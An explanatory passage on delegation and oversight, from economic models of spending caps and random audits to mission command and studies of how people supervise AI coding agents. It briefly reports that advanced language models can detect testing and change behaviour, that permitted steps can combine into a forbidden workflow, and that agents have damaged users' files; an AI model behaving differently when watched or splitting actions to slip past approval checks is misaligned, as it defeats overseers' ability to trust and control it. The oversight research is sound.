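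Even the best cap leaves much overspending. With a bias of 0.25, the buyer spends more than the employer would want in three quarters of all states, and overspends by the full 2,500 in half of all states. The amount is exactly right in only one state. A lower cap would prevent more overspending, but it would also stop the buyer from spending enough when good chairs are expensive.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general rule for finding the balance, which is to set the cap equal to the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has reached it. A cap of 17,500 meets this rule because the buyer reaches it whenever the right amount is 15,000 or more, and the amounts from 15,000 to 20,000 average 17,500. A cap of 19,000 is too high because the buyer would reach it whenever the right amount was at least 16,500, and those amounts average only 18,250.

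### Closer preferences earn more freedom

The best cap rises as the bias shrinks. A buyer who would overspend by 500 should get a cap of 19,500, compared with 17,500 for one who would overspend by 2,500. The closer the agent's preferences are to the principal's, the more freedom the agent should have. Political scientists call this the ally principle, a name they also use for the related claim that a principal does best to appoint the least biased agent available.

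In Holmström's model, the principal knows exactly how biased the agent is. Armstrong drops that assumption and similarly finds that the principal should allow a narrower range of actions when the agent is more likely to have different tastes. A government should therefore set stricter speed limits if a larger share of drivers is reckless, even though those limits also restrict careful drivers.

Freedom is also more valuable when the principal knows less about the circumstances. If the right amount could be anywhere from 5,000 to 25,000, and the buyer would still overspend by 2,500, the benefit of setting the best cap instead of fixing the amount becomes almost seven times as large. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in an earlier version of their paper, call this general pattern the uncertainty principle, but they also construct a case with three unequally likely states in which it fails.

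The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan looked for such patterns in legislation. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), they treated a detailed statute as a small delegation set because it leaves the agency carrying it out with fewer choices. They measured detail by length and compared laws on the same subject, so that a difference in length would not simply reflect a more complicated topic.

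One of their tests used state laws from the mid-1990s on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. Legislatures wrote longer laws when the opposing party held the governorship, as the ally principle predicts. States that paid their legislators more, and so had more professional legislatures, also tended to write more detailed laws, because doing so takes time and expertise. Laws were shorter where the legislature had other ways of controlling the agency, such as the power to block its rules later.

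Their second test used labour laws from parliamentary democracies. Coalition and minority governments produced longer laws than single-party majorities did. In a coalition, the minister who carries out a law may belong to a different party from many of those who voted for it, so the partners have a reason to settle the details beforehand.

The evidence supports the ally principle for real principals, though a statute's length is a rough measure of control because a long statute can give an agency broad new powers and a single sentence can forbid nearly everything. Huber and Shipan's result on capacity also suggests that some broad delegation is involuntary. A part-time legislature may distrust an agency but lack the staff to write a detailed law.

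### Why leave out the middle?

A cap leaves the agent one continuous range of choices, but principals sometimes offer menus with gaps. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, mention hospitals that make volunteers choose between fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

In the standard case, a gap in the permitted amounts does more harm than good. Suppose the employer with the biased buyer forbids amounts between 14,000 and 16,000. A buyer who wanted to spend 14,800 will spend 14,000, and the overspending falls from 2,500 to 1,700. But a buyer who wanted to spend 15,200 will spend 16,000, and the overspending rises to 3,300. If the two cases are equally likely, the employer is worse off on average, because the loss grows with the square of the overspending and the increase in the second case outweighs the reduction in the first.

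The employer could gain from the gap if the cases with lower spending were much more common. Ball and Gao use a condition that rules this out. For a constant bias *b* and a probability density f(s), a single interval is best if

f′(s)/f(s) > −1/b

in every state, which means that the density must not fall too quickly as *s* rises. With a bias of 2,500, the likelihood can drop by about 4 percent for every extra 100 in the right amount. With a bias of 1,000 it can drop by about 10 percent, so the condition is easier to meet when preferences are close.

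*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covers a wider class of preferences, including biases that change with the state, and also finds that a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. A single interval may not be best when the agent reacts too weakly to the circumstances. For example, a buyer might choose to spend 14,000 in a week when the employer would want 10,000, and 16,000 in a week when the employer would want 20,000. Given a free choice, the buyer will be off by 4,000 each time. If the employer allows only 10,000 or 20,000, the buyer will pick the nearer amount, which is what the employer wants in both weeks.

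### Few possible circumstances

Gaps can also be useful when only a few states are possible. Suppose the right amount is 10,000, 15,000 or 20,000, with equal probability, and a buyer free to choose any amount would overspend by 2,000. The employer allows only those three amounts. In the lowest state the buyer would like to spend 12,000, which is closer to 10,000 than to 15,000, so the buyer spends 10,000. The buyer also spends exactly the right amount in the other two states, for the same reason.

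Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure whether a defendant committed murder may be tempted to compromise by convicting the defendant of manslaughter. The judge forbids this if they are sure that the defendant did not commit manslaughter, so they have to decide whether the evidence proves murder, and acquit if it does not.

This trick has limits. With three states, the buyer's bias can be at most 2,500 for the employer to get everything right. Beyond that, a buyer who should spend 10,000 would rather spend 15,000, so the employer has to shift the amounts until the buyer no longer prefers the next one up. Applying Anesi and Seidmann's formula gives these menus:

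| Buyer's bias | Best menu |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000; 15,000; 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 10,333; 15,667; 20,333 |
| 3,500 | 10,667; 16,333; 20,667 |

The ally principle only partly holds here. A more biased buyer gets a menu with higher amounts, not a smaller menu, and the highest amount is more than the employer would ever want to spend. The employer drops an option only when the bias reaches certain critical values. The employer still prefers a less biased buyer, so that version of the principle holds.

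Anesi and Seidmann also show that a principal can do better with a less knowledgeable agent. In the standard case, any amount from 10,000 to 20,000 may be right and the bias is 2,500. A different buyer might be able to tell only whether the right amount is above or below 15,000. The employer offers this buyer two amounts, 12,500 and 17,500. When the right amount is below 15,000, the buyer would like to spend 15,000 on average. That is halfway between the two amounts, and the model assumes that the buyer picks the lower one. With a slightly smaller bias, the buyer would prefer the lower amount without this assumption. The expected loss is 0.021, half the 0.042 that the employer would lose with the expert under the best cap.

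The expert does worse because someone who knows the exact state can overspend a little in almost every state. The other buyer can overspend only by making a large jump, which isn't worth it. Ignorance is not generally desirable, however. If the bias is very small, the expert's knowledge is worth more to the principal, and if it is very large, neither agent should have any discretion.

### Agents who must pay to learn

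Holmström assumes the agent knows the state from the start, while Ball and Gao consider an agent who has to work to discover it and may fail. Aghion and Tirole argued that giving an agent authority can encourage that work. Ball and Gao add that the shape of the delegation set matters as well as its size.

When the bias is small, the best set of permitted actions has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning anything. Suppose a buyer would overspend by only 500. If the right amount averages 15,000, a buyer who does no research would spend 15,500. If the employer forbids amounts between 15,000 and 16,000, that buyer has to choose an amount they like less. A buyer who does the research will often want an amount far from the gap, so the gap gives buyers more reason to do it.

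The small bias helps the employer here. An uninformed buyer is indifferent between 15,000 and 16,000, and can choose 15,000, as the employer would have. With an unbiased buyer, the employer would have to put the gap around 15,000, so each failed investigation would push spending away from the amount they both want. Ball and Gao prove that for a range of research costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, which contradicts the second form of the ally principle.

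The best set of permitted actions may even include one that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent will choose it only after learning that the state is very high, and having that option encourages the agent to investigate the state. Including it can be worthwhile when research is very expensive.

### When the principal knows even less

To calculate the best cap, the employer had to know how likely each state was. A company entering a new market might have no idea. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Delegation without Priors* how such a principal should limit the loss in the worst possible state.

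If the principal has to choose a fixed set of actions, no set does better than the full range from 0 to 1 when the agent's bias is at most 0.5, or than the single action 0.5 when the bias is larger. By this standard, a cap of 17,500 for the chairs would neither help nor hurt, since the worst error is 2,500 with or without it. To justify the cap, the principal would need to know something about the odds.

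The principal can do better by randomly choosing which set of actions to allow. If the buyer's bias is 5,000, the worst-case loss with any fixed set is at least 0.25. Suppose the employer instead fixes the spending at 12,500 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the buyer choose any amount from 15,000 to 20,000. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.188, and He and colleagues' best random rule reduces it to about 0.166. Under that rule, the agent can always choose a low default action, can never choose actions just above it, and may be able to choose from a higher range whose ends are random.

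The combination of a default and a gap is familiar, though few employers would decide a buyer's powers by lottery. He and colleagues give the example of a university department that can offer a standard salary or, for an exceptional candidate, a much higher one. The gap between the two salaries discourages the department from describing every candidate as slightly better than average.

A principal may also be unsure about the agent's preferences, and *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows that this can justify more freedom. The result is compatible with Armstrong's because the two models concern different kinds of ignorance. Armstrong's principal does not know what the agent wants most, whereas the principal in *Robust Delegation* knows the agent's favourite action in every state and is unsure only about the rest of the agent's preferences (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026, *Prior-Free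 Delegation*). The principal in *Robust Delegation* therefore can't predict what the agent will do if the favourite is forbidden.

This matters when a decision has several parts. Suppose the buyer wants chairs that cost 19,000 and arrive on Thursday, but the employer caps the price at 17,500. The buyer might choose plainer chairs that still arrive on Thursday, or keep the same quality and accept delivery on Saturday. The cap could therefore lead the buyer to change the delivery date, which the two had agreed on. If the buyer decides only one thing, such as how much to spend, this problem doesn't arise, and the best set of permitted choices is an ordinary interval.

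In a 2025 presentation of the work, Alonso and colleagues gave an example in which the state is a point in a disk of radius 1. The agent wants the action to match the state, while the principal wants it to be only a fraction λ as far from the centre. If the principal knows the agent's preferences fully, the best delegation set is a smaller disk with a radius of at most λ, which grows steadily as λ rises. If the principal knows only the agent's favourite and prepares for the worst, the answer jumps:

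| λ | Agent's preferences fully known | Only the agent's favourite known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A disk with a radius of at most 0.4 | No freedom |
| 0.6 | A disk with a radius of at most 0.6 | Complete freedom |

Uncertainty can therefore increase or reduce the agent's freedom. Alonso and colleagues also find a new version of the ally principle, in which a principal and agent who agree about enough parts of a decision should leave the agent complete freedom, even over the parts they disagree about. These results depend on the principal being very pessimistic. An employer who has seen the buyer handle a few tight budgets will have some idea what the buyer sacrifices first, and can set limits more confidently.

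Principals who delegate several decisions can also link them, for example by setting one budget for chairs and tables, so that a buyer who spends more on chairs must spend less on tables. McGovern and colleagues note earlier work in which such links help a principal who knows the odds. They prove that, in the cases they study, separate limits are just as good for a principal who knows neither the odds for each decision nor how the decisions are related.

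### Mission command

Armies have long used mission command, another way to give subordinates freedom. A superior states the objective, the reason for it, the available forces and essential limits such as time and boundaries. The subordinate chooses the method and can adapt it without waiting for new orders.

A cap and a statement of purpose address different problems. Holmström's agent already knows what the principal wants but would rather do something else, so explaining the purpose would change nothing. Mission command is designed for willing subordinates who have to work out what the superior wants when the situation changes. For example, "Spend at most 17,500" restrains a buyer with expensive tastes, while "The guests are elderly and will sit for three hours" helps a loyal buyer reject a bargain on stools. An employer can give both instructions.

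The practice developed in the Prussian army during the nineteenth century, and its German name, *Auftragstaktik*, dates from the 1890s. The historian David Stahel, drawing on research by Stephan Leistenschneider, traces it to reforms that began in 1858, when a cabinet order warned superiors against intervening too early. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, believed that no plan was reliable after the first contact with the enemy's main force. An officer who waited for orders might therefore receive them too late to use.

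Other officers feared that so much independence would destroy discipline, and argued for standard procedures. The army's field regulations of 1888 favored independence, but the debate continued. According to Leistenschneider, the supporters of mission command won the argument only after German officers studied the Boer and Russo-Japanese Wars, and the principle entered the drill regulations of 1906.

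Historians doubt that the Prussian army practised such discretion consistently. A famous early example is its victory over Austria at Königgrätz in 1866. Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded one of the Prussian armies, attacked early on his own initiative and came close to defeat before the crown prince's army arrived. His attack looks more like disobedience than intelligent discretion, because he had not properly understood Moltke's strategy.

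Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found that junior commanders rarely acted independently. Better communications and the habit of leading from the front let senior commanders supervise them closely. A training document from 1944 put departures from orders at about 5 percent. That figure probably understates how much discretion officers had, since an officer who chooses how to carry out an open order isn't departing from it. Sigg found senior officers more willing to exceed their orders, and attributed this partly to ambition and rivalry. Those officers had a bias in Holmström's sense, which a clearer statement of purpose would not have removed.

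Mission command depends heavily on shared training. A short order works only if both officers understand its words in the same way and would draw similar conclusions from the same facts. Jörg Muth argues that the Prussian and German armies needed a new type of officer and reformed officer education to produce one. After the First World War, Germany had only about 4,000 officers, which made it easier to build common habits and trust. In terms of the ally principle, such training brings the agent's judgment closer to the principal's, which makes it safer to give the agent more freedom.

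Armies that adopted the doctrine later have found the training harder to copy than the wording. The United States Army's 2019 manual lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. But when Niklas Nilsson studied Swedish company commanders in 2020, he found little tolerance for failure and many administrative demands that conflicted with the doctrine. Søren Sjøgren and Nilsson found in 2025 that senior NATO officers interpreted the written doctrine in different ways, and that exercises tended to reward compliance over risk-taking.

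Even the German tradition, which lets officers on the spot judge that the situation has changed too much for an order to still apply, requires them to justify that decision to their superiors afterwards.

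## Why monitor after delegating, and what can monitoring catch?

A principal who delegates a decision still has good reasons to check what the agent did. Agents who expect a check are less likely to cut corners. If the check comes early enough, the principal can correct a mistake before it does harm. Even a late check helps the principal decide how much freedom to give the agent on the next task.

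When to monitor depends on the purpose. To stop a bad order, the employer must see it before the supplier ships the chairs. An audit six months later is too late for that, but it can still deter the buyer from placing a bad order if the buyer knows when ordering that an audit might follow.

Checks also allow wider delegation, because they show the principal which agents have good judgment. Suppose the employer thinks a new buyer is equally likely to be careful, with 5 percent of purchases turning out badly, or careless, with 30 percent turning out badly. If the employer checks five purchases and all are good, the probability that the buyer is careful rises from 50 to 82 percent. After ten good purchases it is 95 percent, and the employer might reasonably raise the buyer's spending limit.

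*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a similar system for software agents. Agents that have not yet earned trust would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with a good record would work with little intervention. The paper warns that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. An employer who has seen a buyer make ten good purchases of printing paper still knows little about how the buyer will choose chairs.

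### Who does the checking?

A principal who delegates a task can also delegate the job of checking it. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities.

| Who checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The buyer counts the chairs and reports the number | A careless or dishonest buyer may also report carelessly or dishonestly |
| A third party | The caretaker counts the chairs | The caretaker may be lazy, slow or a friend of the buyer |
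| Nobody | The employer pays the invoice and hopes for the best | Mistakes come to light only if they cause trouble |
| The principal | The employer counts the chairs | This takes up time that delegation was meant to save |

The arrangement for monitoring may be explicit, or it may follow from people's roles, as when a company's accountant checks every invoice without being asked. Skipping the check can be sensible for a cheap purchase, such as a stapler.

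A third-party monitor is also an agent with discretion and can do harm, as the monitors in Punjab did when they delayed approvals. The principal may therefore need to check the monitor's work too. In a chain of delegation, where A hires B and B hires C, A often can't observe C at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A would then check how well B monitors C, perhaps with help from an outside body that certifies B's methods.

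### Why not check every step?

Suppose a software agent takes 600 actions to furnish the hall, including searches, emails and payments. If the employer spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes. An employer who could have bought the furniture in three hours has lost time by delegating.

The agent may also have to wait. If the employer is doing other work and takes five minutes on average to respond to each request, the waiting adds up to 50 hours. Twenty seconds is also often too short to judge an action. To decide whether the agent was right to drop supplier A, the employer has to read A's emails and compare the other offers, which repeats much of the agent's work.

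Checking only the result is much quicker than monitoring the process. The employer can count 200 chairs in a few minutes, but won't learn from the count that the agent sent the company's bank details to four suppliers while ordering them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore recommends monitoring the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result.

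### The arithmetic of random audits

The employer can also check a few actions at random. Suppose the buyer can gain *G* by cheating on a purchase, for example by accepting a gift from a supplier. The employer audits each purchase with probability *p*, an audit exposes cheating with probability *d*, and a buyer who is caught pays a penalty *F*. A buyer who cares only about money will stay honest if

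p × d × F > G.

With a gain of 100, an audit rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, this becomes 0.05 × 0.8 × F > 100, so the penalty must exceed 2,500. That is 25 times the gain, because a buyer who cheats is caught only 1 time in 25. If the buyer must also hand back the 100 when caught, the penalty only has to exceed 2,400.

| Audit rate | Audits per 600 purchases | Penalty must exceed |
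|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 12,500 |
| 5% | 30 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 120 | 625 |
| 100% | 600 | 125 |

The buyer may not have 12,500 to lose, which limits how much the employer can save on audits by raising the penalty. One remedy is a bond. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that agents put money into escrow before they start and forfeit it if a challenge to their work succeeds. If the buyer puts up 1,000, the employer has to audit slightly more than 12.5 percent of purchases.

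Large penalties also hurt honest agents when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors mistake 1 percent of the honest purchases they check for dishonest ones. A buyer who makes 600 honest purchases a year, 5 percent of which are audited, can expect to lose 750 a year to false findings. Good buyers may refuse the job or demand higher pay.

The audit rate should also rise with the amount the buyer could gain by cheating. With a penalty of 2,500, a purchase on which the buyer could gain 1,000 needs an audit rate above 50 percent. An employer who audits every purchase at the same rate will either waste time checking the pens or check the furniture too rarely to deter cheating.

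Random audits can deter most cheating while catching very little of it. At the rates above, the employer has only a 4 percent chance of catching any particular bad purchase, and about a 22 percent chance of catching at least one if 6 of 600 purchases are bad. The low detection rate matters little if the threat of an audit keeps the buyer honest. But the threat does much less to prevent honest mistakes, and auditing 5 percent of purchases leaves nearly all of those mistakes uncorrected.

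### Agents that bear no penalty

A software agent has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so the penalty *F* is effectively zero. Raising the audit rate from 5 to 100 percent would therefore not deter it.

Penalties can still influence the people behind the software. A company that has to pay for its agent's bad purchases has a reason to improve the agent or restrict what it can buy. The bonds and reputations in *Intelligent AI Delegation* would probably work mainly this way, as would its rule that each contractor answers for the subcontractors it hires. Developers can also train a model against misconduct that an audit has uncovered. Like punishment, this makes the misconduct rarer, but it works by changing the agent and doesn't require the agent to fear anything.

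If audits don't deter faults, they benefit the principal only through what the principal can correct or learn from them. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's actions are faulty, a check finds 80 percent of faults, and finding one saves 500. Each check then saves 4 on average. If the principal's time is worth 100 an hour, a 20-second check costs about 0.56 and is worth making. If only one action in a thousand is faulty, the check saves 0.40 on average and isn't worth making for the correction alone.

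The findings from monitoring may be more useful when the agent is software than when it is a person. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, so a fault that shows up in one customer's records probably affects others too. The developer can then fix it for everyone.

A check is informative only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites evidence that advanced language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A principal can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of recorded actions after the work is done, since the agent could not have known which ones the principal would check.

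### Police patrols and fire alarms

A principal can look for problems itself or wait for others to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, used this distinction to defend the US Congress against the charge that it neglected its duty to oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

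McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress prefers fire alarms and that this preference is sensible. Patrols spend much of their time on decisions nobody objects to, and they miss many that draw objections because they examine only a sample. With fire alarms, other people do most of the searching. A legislature that holds few hearings may therefore still have considerable control over its agencies.

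Suppose 10 of a buyer's 100 purchases went wrong. An employer who opens 20 purchase files at random will find two of the bad purchases on average. If the staff complain about six of the bad purchases and five good ones, the employer can find those six by opening 11 files.

Relying on complaints works only when somebody notices the harm and has a reason to report it. Guests will complain if a chair collapses, but nobody will complain that the buyer paid 2,000 too much, because the employer is the only loser and doesn't know. A supplier who lost the order might complain that it went to the buyer's cousin, but might also complain after a fair decision. The employer has more reason to believe a complaint if making it took some trouble, or if the supplier would lose future business by making a false one.

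A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because it may mean only that people have given up, as in Lipsky's examples of housing violations and burglaries. Organized groups have the resources to watch an agency closely and complain often, so a legislature that relies on alarms will hear more from them than from people with less time and money.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a disagreement about whether oversight works. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so delegation would amount to giving up control. Others assume that oversight is enough to limit the problem. Both assumptions seem too general, since a legislature may learn a lot about an agency that closes post offices and very little about one that sets safety standards for chemicals whose effects take decades to appear.

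Fire-alarm monitoring, which relies on complaints, is also a poor way to prevent irreversible harm because the complaints usually come afterwards. An employer might wait for complaints about chairs, which a supplier can take back, but inspect the fire exits before the hall opens.

### Visible work and visible results

Some work is easy to observe while the agent is doing it, and some is easier to judge by its results. In *Bureaucracy*, first published in 1989, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (2000) used this distinction to divide government agencies into four types.

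| Type of agency | Can managers see the activities? | Can managers see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office collecting payments |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A police force on patrol |

An organization can change type. In peacetime, generals can watch soldiers drill but can't see whether the drills would win a battle, so they insist on correct procedure. In war, they may lose sight of a unit for hours but will learn whether it took its objective. Mission command therefore suits war better, which may help explain why modern armies find it hard to practise in peacetime.

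Monitoring is hardest for the managers of a coping agency. A police chief can't see what most officers are doing, and a fall in crime may have nothing to do with their work. Managers tend to act on complaints because they have little other information. They may also judge officers by whatever they can count, such as arrests, which can lead officers to make more arrests without making the public safer.

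The program that runs an AI agent can record every search, email and payment, so actions that would go unseen in a human buyer's week appear in a list of 600 entries. The list shows what the agent did but often not why. Some agents also write out their reasoning, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that this text does not always match what happens inside the model.

In that paper, "verifiability" means how easily, and at what cost, a principal can check a result. Mathematical proofs and some computer programs are highly verifiable because software can check them, so the principal hardly needs to trust the agent. Open-ended research is very hard to verify, so it needs either a trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

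*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends dividing a task until someone can check the result of every part. In the chair order, the number of chairs, the price and the delivery date are easy to check. Comfort is harder to check because it remains a matter of taste however the task is divided. Every part can also pass its check while the whole task fails. Suppose the employer requires approval for any order above 5,000, and the buyer places four orders of 4,900 with the same supplier. Each order is within the rule, but together they avoid the approval the employer wanted for large purchases. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, where the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

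### When control reduces effort

Monitoring and restrictions can also make people less willing to work. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) gave each agent 120 points and each principal none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount. If agents cared only about money, they would give as little as possible, so setting a minimum would always help the principal.

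The size of the minimum varied between groups. These were the average amounts that agents gave up:

| Minimum available to the principal | Principal imposed it | Principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The lowest minimum did the most harm. A minimum of 5 required only a little from selfish agents, but it led generous agents to give much less. A minimum of 20 forced selfish agents to give more, which nearly made up for the lost generosity. Most of the agents who reacted badly to being controlled said it was a signal of distrust. Many principals seem to have foreseen the harm, since only about a quarter imposed the minimum when it was 5, compared with about half when it was 20.

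In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. The hidden costs they found were mostly small and usually didn't cancel out the benefit of the minimum. The original finding shows that control can backfire, but a principal shouldn't expect it to routinely.

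It also matters who imposes the control. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini compared control by the principal with control by a third party. Agents worked harder when the principal chose not to control them than when the third party made that choice, so part of the effect may come from agents rewarding trust rather than punishing distrust. Agents also seem to accept control more readily when they consider it legitimate, for instance when it protects the principal's property or binds both sides.

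These experiments test a minimum requirement rather than observation, and the agent's effort in them is a gift. A salaried buyer who knows that the company audits 5 percent of all purchases has less reason to feel insulted. Aghion and Tirole's argument for leaving an agent alone also doesn't depend on hurt feelings. There is little reason to expect a program to do less because an employer has set a minimum.

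### How people supervise coding agents

Some unusually detailed evidence of how principals monitor agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Early versions asked users to approve each action by default, but users could switch on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share was over 40 percent by about 750 sessions.

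Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving every action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

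The interpretation is plausible, but the numbers don't show that experienced users watch more closely. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People who have completed 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after 20. Even the more experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption.

Harder tasks got less step-by-step supervision. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

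The agent did some of the monitoring itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to ask for approval. Such questions save the user from watching for every doubtful decision, but they can't catch mistakes the agent doesn't notice.

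Only 0.8 percent of actions on the developer service appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones. An employer could check those in under two minutes, but someone or something would first have to identify them. A Claude model classified the actions, and it did not have access to everything that happened after each one. All these data cover one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and programming made up nearly half of the developer service's use.

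More recent figures suggest that approval had become close to automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic therefore changed the default on most of its individual and team plans from August 14, so that a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

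### Approving without reading

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. To see whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on programming tasks. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

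Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and testers refused six of the 116 it missed. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran this study while promoting the automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own files. People may read more carefully when a mistake could destroy a year of their work. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same at the start.

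At that level of attention, approving everything is hardly better than a small audit. A tired employer who looks at all 600 actions might catch 5 percent of the dangerous ones. An employer who reads a random 30 carefully enough to notice 80 percent of the dangerous actions among them will catch 4 percent of the total. The second employer could spend more than six minutes on each action and still finish sooner than the first, who spends 20 seconds on each of the 600. Unlike an audit, approving in advance can stop the harm, but only in the few cases where the employer notices the danger.

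People behaved similarly before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarizes research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that users tended to accept consent notices that looked familiar. Warnings could work, but how well depended heavily on their design.

Skimming can be a reasonable response to many harmless requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who spends 20 seconds reading each one will read for more than five and a half hours per dangerous request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A company that treats every approval as evidence of what users want could therefore give its agents more freedom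 than users intended.

Many requests also contain too little information for a user to judge them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 cases, and the request was uninformative in 31. A few cases involved both problems.

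*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends letting routine actions through and requiring more thought from the overseer when stakes or uncertainty are high, for example by asking for a written reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that only adjusting checks to the risk promises both good security and little fatigue. In May it found no such system in commercial use, but Anthropic's automatic check works on a similar principle. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to their live systems.

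Badly designed approval can also put blame in the wrong place. Someone who clicks "yes" 600 times has formal authority over every action but little real authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against including people in a process merely so they can take responsibility for results they couldn't control.

Another option is to ask people to approve a plan before the work starts. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. The difference suggests that people read the plans, although they may just disagree with plans more often. A plan for buying chairs might fit on one page and reveal that the agent intends to order from a supplier the employer distrusts. But the employer approves the plan before the agent has made any phone calls, so the plan can't show what the agent will do if a supplier turns out to have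 only 180 chairs.

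## Why are an agent's choices hard to predict when its instructions are fixed?

An agent's result is often much easier to predict than the steps it will take to get there. An employer may be nearly certain that an experienced buyer will have 200 chairs in the hall by Friday, and still have no idea which supplier they will come from.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. At each junction, the visitor can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but confidently expects to reach the airport. The visitor would expect the same if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and had to take completely different streets.

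The visitor's prediction relies on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. An employer needs similar beliefs about a buyer. If the buyer would rather give the order to a cousin's unreliable firm, the employer's confidence about Friday is misplaced. These beliefs also support a prediction only about the result. They give the visitor no reason to expect the friend to obey the speed limit.

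### The same forecast of moves, different forecasts of the winner

An amateur trying to predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can only guess the best move they can find themselves. They would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Yet they expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster, so their belief that Kasparov is better affects only their prediction of who will win.

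*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer gives each of Deep Blue's legal moves a probability, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but they expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

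Suppose that for each purchase of chairs, exactly one of two suppliers, A and B, can deliver on time, and the employer thinks each is equally likely to be that supplier. One buyer phones to find out which supplier can, and another chooses by tossing a coin.

| | Buyer who phones | Buyer who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ordering from A | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the purchase succeeds | 100% | 50% |
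| Chance that ten purchases in a row succeed | 100% | 0.1% |

The first buyer's choice depends on which supplier can deliver, and a forecast of the choices alone leaves out that dependence. In chess the whole board is visible, so the observer has all the facts but lacks the computing power to work out what follows from each position.

### Could anyone who predicted every move play as well?

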